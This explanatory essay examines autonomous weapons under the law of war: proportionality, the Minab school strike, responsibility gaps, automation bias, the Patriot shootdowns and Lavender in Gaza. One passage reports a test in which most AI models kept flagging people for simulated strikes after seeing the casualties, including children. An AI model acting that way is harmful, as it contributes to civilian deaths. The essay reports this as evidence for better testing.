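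Vals AI thinks a more immediate risk is that people will use chatbots to label large amounts of combat video and train targeting systems on those labels. If a chatbot labels ambulances as targets, a small classifier trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and testers will miss the error if they check the classifier against labels from the same chatbot.

Better models won't necessarily remove the problem. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) found that models could do some targeting tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before, such as locating people from scraps of information. Locating someone is a different skill from knowing whether the law allows an attack on them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should test models together with the databases, officers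 and time pressure of a real targeting chain, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently under those conditions.

### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even when a target is lawful, the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and the two cannot be measured in the same unit.

Software can help estimate the harm. Armed forces have long used computer models of blast and building types to predict how many people a bomb would kill at a given hour. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Destroying a bridge may decide a battle if an enemy column has to cross it tonight, but achieve almost nothing if the column crossed this morning, and a drone's camera would show the same bridge in both cases.

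Suppose a machine could calculate whether an attack is proportionate. Let *H* be the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* the military advantage, and *r* the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The weapon may attack if *H* ≤ *rA*. A computer can estimate *H*, and a commander can provide a rough *A* by telling it how much a target matters, but nobody can supply *r*. The treaty gives no figure, and engineers can't train a model to find one because lawyers have no agreed set of past attacks classified as proportionate or excessive.

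Even *H* involves a choice about how to treat risk. A strike certain to kill one person and a strike with a 1% chance of killing 100 both have an expected toll of one death. Many people would judge them differently, and the rule gives no guidance on whether they should.

Commanders don't have a value for *r* either. They make a judgement, and a court would ask whether a reasonable commander could have made it. A current language model can write a plausible assessment of the same facts, but its plausibility isn't evidence that it is sound when nobody has a correct answer to check it against. An officer might still find the assessment useful as a list of things to consider.

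A commander can decide in advance how much civilian harm a strike may cause. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy air-defence radars before a bombing raid and program it to strike only if it estimates that no more than one civilian will die. The drone then only has to compare its estimate with that limit. But if headquarters cancels the raid half an hour after launch, destroying a radar has much less military value, and a strike that would probably kill a civilian may have become unlawful. The drone's limit is still one, and if jamming has cut the communications link, nobody can change it.

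Limits of this kind are therefore valid only while the plan behind them stays the same, which is a good reason to keep flights short. The simplest limit is zero civilian harm. If no civilians are present, as the ICRC's proposal would require, there is no harm to them to weigh against military advantage, so the weapon doesn't need to assess the wider war.

### Checking the target and calling off the attack

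The most important precautions for an autonomous weapon are verifying the target and cancelling the attack when the facts change. In the Minab strike, the attackers failed to verify the target, though it is not clear how much AI contributed.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, about 120 of them schoolchildren, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says there is no final count. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, from Iranian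 data that nobody could independently verify.

In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold American forces responsible for a war crime. It found that they had aimed at the school building itself and had been reckless in not adequately checking intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The US State Department rejected the report, and the Pentagon has not published its own inquiry.

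Much of the public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, that the military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite pictures showed dividing walls by about 2017. They also said an analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a separate system that did not feed the targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran*, that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

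The officials also said that some staff trusted the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to notice stale or contradictory records. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the Pentagon's targeting platform, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he doesn't know what role it played. No published official finding shows that AI chose the school. The reported failures were mostly in the records and in the work of people who should have checked them.

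In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo describes how the automatic check that some targeting experts want might have worked at Minab. A program would compare the old military entry with recent satellite pictures, a news report of the school's opening and its enrolment figures, and warn that they conflict. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for facts that would disqualify a target, and someone familiar with it told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies. No figures show how many it misses. Such a program can use only the records it can reach, so it would have missed the analyst's note unless someone had connected the two systems.

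Still, searching public records is a more promising job for AI than judging a building from above. Opus 5.5 usually marked the school in pictures that showed the dividing wall. A search for the words "school" and "Minab" would not have depended on recognising a playground.

Cancelling an attack is harder because the weapon has to notice something new while it is flying. Suppose, as an invented example, that civilian cars enter a valley at random times, on average once every two hours. The chance that a car arrives is about 8% in ten minutes, 39% in an hour and 95% in six hours. A commander who looks at the valley and launches a ten-minute attack can rely mostly on what they saw. In a six-hour attack, the weapon would almost certainly have to recognise a car and stop, or someone would have to be watching.

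In Vals AI's remaining test, models looked at pictures from an observation drone and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw the casualties. Most kept reporting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and saw pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults and two small children, all of whom the simulated strikes hit, before it declined to continue. The researchers had asked the models a narrow question, so the result is weak evidence about a weapon instructed to look for reasons to stop. But it is a good reason to write and test such instructions, because the models were mostly not that cautious on their own.

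Machines have one advantage in applying the laws of war. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and the law accepts this because attackers need only take feasible precautions. A drone that can recognise a bus and turn away makes a further precaution possible. If the choice in a particular attack is between that drone and an artillery barrage, the drone may well be the more lawful weapon, even if it fails to recognise some buses.

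### Where the answer is already yes, and where it isn't

People often apply these rules badly themselves. In 2017, two New York Times reporters visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians, while the American-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 strikes. Not every such death was unlawful or a mistake, but commanders clearly had a poor understanding of what their strikes did.

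The pace of recent wars increases the number of such mistakes, whether people or machines make them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. At that pace, even a 1% error rate would have meant more than three wrongful strikes a day.

Autonomous weapons have a long record over the open sea and in the air. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have used them since the early 1980s. Sari points out that most have been aimed at things such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Their record is good mainly because commanders chose where to switch them on, but it is not perfect. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British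 Tornado and an American F/A-18 after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen. Finding the right targets is also harder in a busy strait than in the middle of an ocean, because a weapon looking for warships in a strait has to avoid hitting tankers, ferries and hospital ships.

Armoured vehicles and radars in areas that civilians have left are the next easiest case. The tank-hunting drone can probably meet the legal standard there if it flies briefly over a small area and its testers have tried it against wrecks, tractors and ambulances, but this becomes less likely with every hour it flies.

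By the arithmetic in the table, a weapon that hunts people on a front line with almost no civilians would rarely hit someone it should not attack. Those it is likely to hit wrongly are medics, the wounded and people trying to surrender. They are hard to recognise, and there are so few of them that errors would barely change an average accuracy figure. No public test shows that a machine can reliably spare them.

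Towns are the hardest place to apply all three rules. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the weapons with driverless cars, which needed years of driving data and strict testing and still work only in limited, carefully mapped areas. Weapons have had no equivalent data or testing. A town at war also changes too quickly for maps to stay accurate, and people there try to fool the sensors. A commander in a town could sensibly use software to check a list of targets for schools and clinics, but would have no sound basis for releasing a weapon to find fighters by itself.

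## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Suppose an army sends a drone over farmland for an hour to destroy mobile rocket launchers. A farmer and his son drive through the area in a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes, which look much like launch tubes from above. The drone's classifier labels the lorry a launcher, and the drone dives on it, killing them both. Jamming had cut the radio link, so nobody in the army saw the lorry before the strike. Their family will want to know who is to blame.

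### Sparrow's argument

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if nobody could fairly take the blame for such deaths, armies should not use the weapon at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. People fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for each death in it, above all for each civilian death.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, it is unfair to blame the programmers.
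3. It is also unfair to blame the commander who launched it.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He also expects soldiers to fight more brutally if prosecutors have nobody to charge. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

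The programmers are clearly to blame for the farmer's death if they carelessly trained the classifier without any pictures of farm vehicles. But if they warned the army that the classifier confuses pipes with launch tubes, responsibility passes to whoever used the weapon anyway. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers of a weapon that keeps learning after it leaves the factory is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

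The commander is a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow allows that it may be fair to hold officers responsible for autonomous weapons in the same way, if autonomy means only that a weapon's behaviour is hard to predict. But armies buy these weapons because they choose their own targets, and he thinks that the more they really do so, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

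An army could destroy a robot that killed unlawfully, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. He argues that sending such a robot to war would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea of responsible robots more seriously, but a classifier that matches shapes is not a plausible candidate for responsibility.

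Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to escape their commanders' full control but are too young to bear the blame. Andreas Matthias had called the general problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must either ban machines whose makers cannot foresee their behaviour or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

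Whether Sparrow's argument applies depends on how autonomous the weapon is. His example is an aircraft whose AI knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. The drone over the farmland has no aims of its own and mislabels a lorry. Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and the drone seems to belong with them. On his terms, its commander could fairly be held responsible for the farmer's death. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, he acknowledged a similar limit to his argument that these weapons disrespect their victims. The strongest form of that argument works only if the robot, and not the person who sent it, does the killing.

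### Blaming whoever sent it

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that anyone who launches an unpredictable weapon is reckless, and so responsible for what it does. A man who fires through a hedge without looking is to blame if he hits a walker, even though he never chose to hit her. Likewise, people can blame the commander for the launch, which he controlled, even though he did not choose the lorry.

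Simpson and Müller (2015) make a similar point about child soldiers in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They argue that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children Kony abducted and armed for the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, so there is no gap in responsibility. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who is not quite competent to use it is negligent, like handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home. They think deploying a nearly competent robot is negligent too, and that the blame will usually reach senior officers and politicians.

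This reply works well if the commander ignored a warning about pipes, but not if everyone was careful. Suppose testers had tried the drone against hundreds of farm vehicles, it had almost never made a mistake, and scouts had reported the area empty that morning. The launch would then not have been reckless, even though the drone killed the farmer.

### Risks that people accept in advance

Simpson and Müller compare such cases to ordinary engineering. A public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, say strong enough for vehicles of up to five tonnes and for all but the rarest floods. If it collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody is to blame, because the money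 needed to make every bridge that strong could do more good elsewhere.

If regulators accept that an anti-malarial drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations can't show whether something went wrong. Only the figures for everyone who took the drug show whether it meets the standard. The company may owe that patient compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy.

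Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous weapons the same way. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within its stated limits. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, the remaining mistakes, perhaps one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants, would be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller therefore reject Sparrow's opening premise. They think the important question is whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it.

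They say an army may use autonomous weapons only if it meets two conditions. Civilians must face less risk from the army when it uses these weapons than they would from an army made up only of people, and the army must make the remaining risk as low as technology allows.

An obvious objection is that the attacker's soldiers escape danger while foreign civilians, who never agreed to the risk, suffer from the weapon's mistakes. Simpson and Müller answer by adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only about 11 people die, but a minority faces more danger for everyone else's sake. A second policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. About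 ten people die, and nobody is in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon resembles the second policy.

Their test should require an army to compare the risks for each group of civilians, because an average could hide a minority whom the weapon endangers. Suppose the drone kills half as many civilians as soldiers would, but most of those it kills are farmers carrying pipes. The farmers are then like the million people in the comparison whose risk went up.

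In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest another solution, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A general who accepted it would not become guilty of the farmer's death, because people can't acquire guilt by volunteering for it. But the family would have someone who owed them an explanation, and the general would have a strong reason to ask how the weapon handles objects like pipes before agreeing.

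### What the law offers the farmer's family

A war crime requires a guilty mind as well as an unlawful act. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the treaties describe this state of mind differently. The 1977 Protocol covers people who attack civilians "wilfully", while the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers those who do so "intentionally". A commander who programmed the drone to hunt farm lorries would be guilty under either. It is unsettled whether a commander who was only reckless about hitting them would be guilty.

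Failing to check a target properly breaks the rule of precautions. It is not a war crime in itself, but prosecutors can use it as evidence that an attacker meant to hit civilians. It is also unclear whether an operator who watches the drone line up on the lorry and does nothing commits a crime. States drafting the Rome Statute considered a general rule on such failures to act but could not agree on one.

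Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known of crimes by the people under their command and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a robot cannot commit a crime because it cannot intend one, so its commander has no crime to prevent. The doctrine would still apply if a soldier under the commander deliberately misused the weapon.

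Command responsibility would not be easy to prove even if it were extended to machines. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, in which appeal judges at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough for criminal liability. The Rome Statute's test is broader because it includes commanders who "should have known". But a commander may see no sign of trouble before a drone makes a fatal mistake.

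The state is easier to hold responsible. It answers for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack, and it must make reparation if they broke the law. Even so, a mistake made despite all feasible care may not break the law of war, and the farmer's widow would usually depend on her own government to press the claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime.

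Suing the army or the drone's maker would be harder still, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch explains that the American armed forces are immune from suits over combat in wartime and over acts abroad. Contractors are also immune from suits over wartime acts, and over weapons they build to government specifications without deliberately misleading the military. Even without those immunities, the widow would have to prove a defect in complex software. A wrongful death does not prove one, because the drone may have worked as its designers intended.

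Diplomats have partly addressed this question in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts in Geneva. It affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and would require states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed that part of the draft in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), but insisted that accountability is possible only under meaningful human control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, criticizes the experts' latest report for including no duties for the companies that build these weapons.

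He also uses the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia to argue that intent disappears, because the drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But if they directed it to the station, as the New York Times reported, the case is weaker evidence of a responsibility gap than he suggests. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a crime whether or not anyone dies. Unless the station was serving the Ukrainian army, a prosecutor could charge whoever chose it without showing that they foresaw the three deaths. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) points out that the drone ran on an Nvidia chip that was not designed as a weapon. Any law on makers' liability would have to distinguish the company that wrote the targeting software from the one that sold a general-purpose chip.

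### Which gaps a statute could close

Most of these gaps are legal, and legislators could close them.

| Gap | In the farm case | What legislators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness may not be enough for a war crime | The commander ignored a warning about pipes | Make a reckless launch a crime |
| Command responsibility requires a human subordinate | A drone cannot commit a crime | Make commanders liable for failing to prevent a weapon's foreseeable errors |
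| Armed forces and contractors are immune from suits | The widow cannot sue | Lift the immunity, or pay victims without proof of fault |
| Everyone took proper care | The drone still mistook the pipes | Order compensation, but nobody is guilty |

The gap in the last row is moral. A statute could declare the commander guilty anyway, but a court would then punish someone who had done nothing wrong, which is the unfairness Sparrow warned about. Human Rights Watch objects that compensating victims without establishing fault neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done. That is a good objection when someone was careless, but if nobody was, no one deserves punishment.

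People also escape punishment when humans do all the targeting. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Even the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers deliberately killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, led to only one conviction.

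Sparrow could reply that at My Lai there were guilty people whom the courts failed to punish, whereas with an autonomous weapon there may be no guilty person to find. This difference matters for deterrence, because a soldier who might go to prison has a reason to hold back even if most offenders go unpunished, though it probably matters less to victims' families. A fair comparison would set accountability for autonomous weapons against the accountability that armies actually provide, which is often poor.

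### A name on the early decisions

Settling a weapon's purpose before building it can make it easier to establish who is responsible for an unlawful killing. For example, a named officer could sign a document stating that a drone is for destroying rocket launchers, that testers must try it against farm vehicles, and that nobody may use it where such vehicles are common. If the drone then killed a farmer, investigators would ask whether the tests took place, whether the limits were sensible and whether the commander kept to them. They could answer these questions without working out why the classifier mistook the farmer's vehicle for a rocket launcher.

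Michael Carey, who works on AI governance, proposes something similar for the battlefield in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each, and set how much autonomy a weapon may use there and for how long. The drone would carry the map on board, so the limits would still apply if it lost its link. Each limit would have an author and an expiry time, so if the farmland was marked as empty, that decision could be traced to a person. Carey admits that the hard part is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves.

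Some decisions have to be made before a weapon is used, because its design fixes them. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli compares ways of organising a drone swarm. If each drone needs its own confirmation before attacking, investigators can trace every strike. If the swarm succeeds whenever enough drones get through, no single drone's record shows whether the attack was lawful. If one drone leads, responsibility is easier to locate, but an enemy can mislead the whole swarm by fooling that drone. A commander can't find a human decision afterwards if the design never required one, so Oktenli wants weapon reviewers to identify where each decision is made before the swarm flies. He also wants records that nobody can alter, though these show only what the sensors reported, which may be false.

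A signature is less useful when many people each made part of the decision. In the farm case, one team chose the training pictures, an engineer set the score needed to attack, a tester used a desert range, a lawyer approved the drone for rural areas and an intelligence officer marked the valley as empty. Suppose the army tolerates one wrongful strike in 500, and each of these five choices adds a risk of one in 1,000. No single choice looks reckless, but together they bring the risk to about one in 200, two and a half times the limit. Bo and colleagues find the law unclear about how to divide duties among so many people, and about when a developer's work could count as taking part in a war crime.

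Making one person responsible for the total risk would help, because that person would have a reason to add up the individual risks. But weapons can stay in service for decades, so the officer who signed a weapon's certification may have retired long before it kills someone unlawfully. A weapon that keeps learning can also change until its certification no longer covers what it does, as Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns, so any substantial change should require a new signature as well as a new review.

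The person who signs must also be able to refuse. The respondent who warned early that a tool would invent details in leases had no power to stop the project. If an officer in that position had signed for the drone, the family would be given the name of someone who could not have stopped its use.

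## Does human approval amount to control?

Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it notices when the machine is wrong. Campaigners demand meaningful human control and the Pentagon promises "appropriate levels of human judgment", so both sides rely on a person's decision. But an officer who has the power to refuse a strike may never use it.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

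Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to fire at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile, which is an error of commission, or to ignore a real missile because no alarm sounded, which is an error of omission.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that the crew of the Vincennes did this when they rejected their combat system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner as civilian. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the passengers, because the crew made the error themselves.

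### An experiment with 9,000 adults

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who trusts machines too much. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. They then classified ten more, with some features hidden and either seven or ten seconds for each picture.

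After most answers, an adviser gave its opinion and participants could change their answers. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People least familiar with AI changed their answers after an algorithm's advice about 19% of the time. The rate rose to 29% among people with moderate familiarity, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with no experience distrust AI, people with a little overestimate it, and people with a lot know when to question it. Experience also seemed to improve judgement. Among participants who did badly during practice, about half the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

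The curve shows how easily advice changed people's answers. This is not quite the same as automation bias, because switching to a right answer is a good use of advice. Participants identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the results for the most knowledgeable participants are based on very few people.

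### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

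Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). This is encouraging for the nearly 60 governments that have endorsed training to reduce automation bias. But the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the civilians, and took the test three years later, so the study can't show that training caused the difference.

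The reported figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm disagreed with the participant. But if 702 people did five easier rounds each, with an algorithm as adviser in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 algorithm-advised trials, including those in which the algorithm agreed, and they report 1,592. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, and keeping a correct answer that the algorithm has confirmed is not a rejection of its advice.

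Both experiments probably understate automation bias in war. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while an officer checking a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas real systems are right far more often. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has approved 200 good suggestions in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

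### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot missile battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system to explain that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles, for which a high risk of error was acceptable. But Patriot works lower in the sky, among friendly aircraft. When the army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles left crews too little time to handle each shot.

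On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could match them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the Tornado's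 crew didn't know about. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any shot. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile struck an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

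Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that officials often considered the legal requirement for "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He doubts training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within seconds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses Patriot as an example of automation bias caused by an organisation's own policies.

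Automatic mode did stop the missiles it was meant for. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. But allied aircraft made 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements.

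The Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force went further and allowed batteries to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can ask for permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so we don't know how much harm the rule would have caused.

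These mistakes have continued. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members survived.

### Twenty seconds per target

When decision-support software suggests a wrong target, a person's check may be the last safeguard before a strike. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected fighters in Gaza. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officials, according to John's CNN report, *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham.

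The investigation, available in English in the AI Incident Database, alleges that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source described staff as a "rubber stamp" who spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The army reportedly did this knowing that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

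At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those people would have been marked wrongly. The reported check would have caught few of them, even if the officer had spent ten minutes on each name, because it only confirmed that the target was male. If a fighter gave away his phone and the program kept treating its owner as a fighter, the check would catch the mistake only if the new owner was female.

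Israel denies this account. The Israeli army told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

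*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify the disputed claims without access to the army's systems, although it finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Kahn and colleagues think that the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of that threshold, which an officer reviewing names one by one could do little to change.

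The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since an army can require an independent check and still have officers who rush it. Records of how long each approval took and how often officers refused would show whether they rushed.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Somebody was formally in charge in all these cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that this is not enough because a person may be able to press the button but lack the information, options or understanding to use it well. They adapt a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their actions to derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

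They call one condition tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would behave differently if the facts were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to look for snow, so it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf.

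Patriot failed the tracking condition when it fired at the Tornado. The commanders' reason for shooting was to stop Iraqi missiles, but the computer was matching a flight profile that a friendly jet could also have.

The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped design or use it and properly understood it. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready apparently didn't know, or had forgotten, that they would fire. An investigator would have to look further back, at whoever chose automatic mode and trained the officer.

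Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Some writers, including Peter Asaro, think control always requires such approval, while others think careful planning beforehand can be enough. By these two conditions, a Phalanx gun on the open sea could be under meaningful control in automatic mode, because almost anything flying fast toward the ship there is a threat and the captain understands how the gun will react. Lavender, if officers used it as +972 reported, would not be under meaningful control, even though a person approved every name.

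The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A weapon that reliably carried out a general's order to attack a village would pass both tests. Human control therefore has to supplement the law of war rather than replace it.

### What an inspector could check

The conditions are abstract, but an inspector with access to a system's records could test much of what they require.

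| What to check | Question for the inspector | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Could a competent officer examine the evidence in the time available? | Approvals take seconds, however hard the case |
| Information shown | Does the officer see the underlying evidence, its age and anything that contradicts it? | The screen gives only a name and a score |
| Power to refuse | What happens to an officer who says no or doesn't answer? | The weapon fires by default, or only refusals need explaining |
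| Refusal rate | How often do officers refuse, compared with how often the system is wrong? | Officers refuse far fewer targets than the known error rate |

No single measure is enough to show whether human approval amounts to control. Suppose a program is wrong about ten of every 100 targets. If officers refuse only one, they approve at least nine wrong targets. If they refuse ten, they may have found all the errors, or they may have refused ten at random, which would catch only one error on average.

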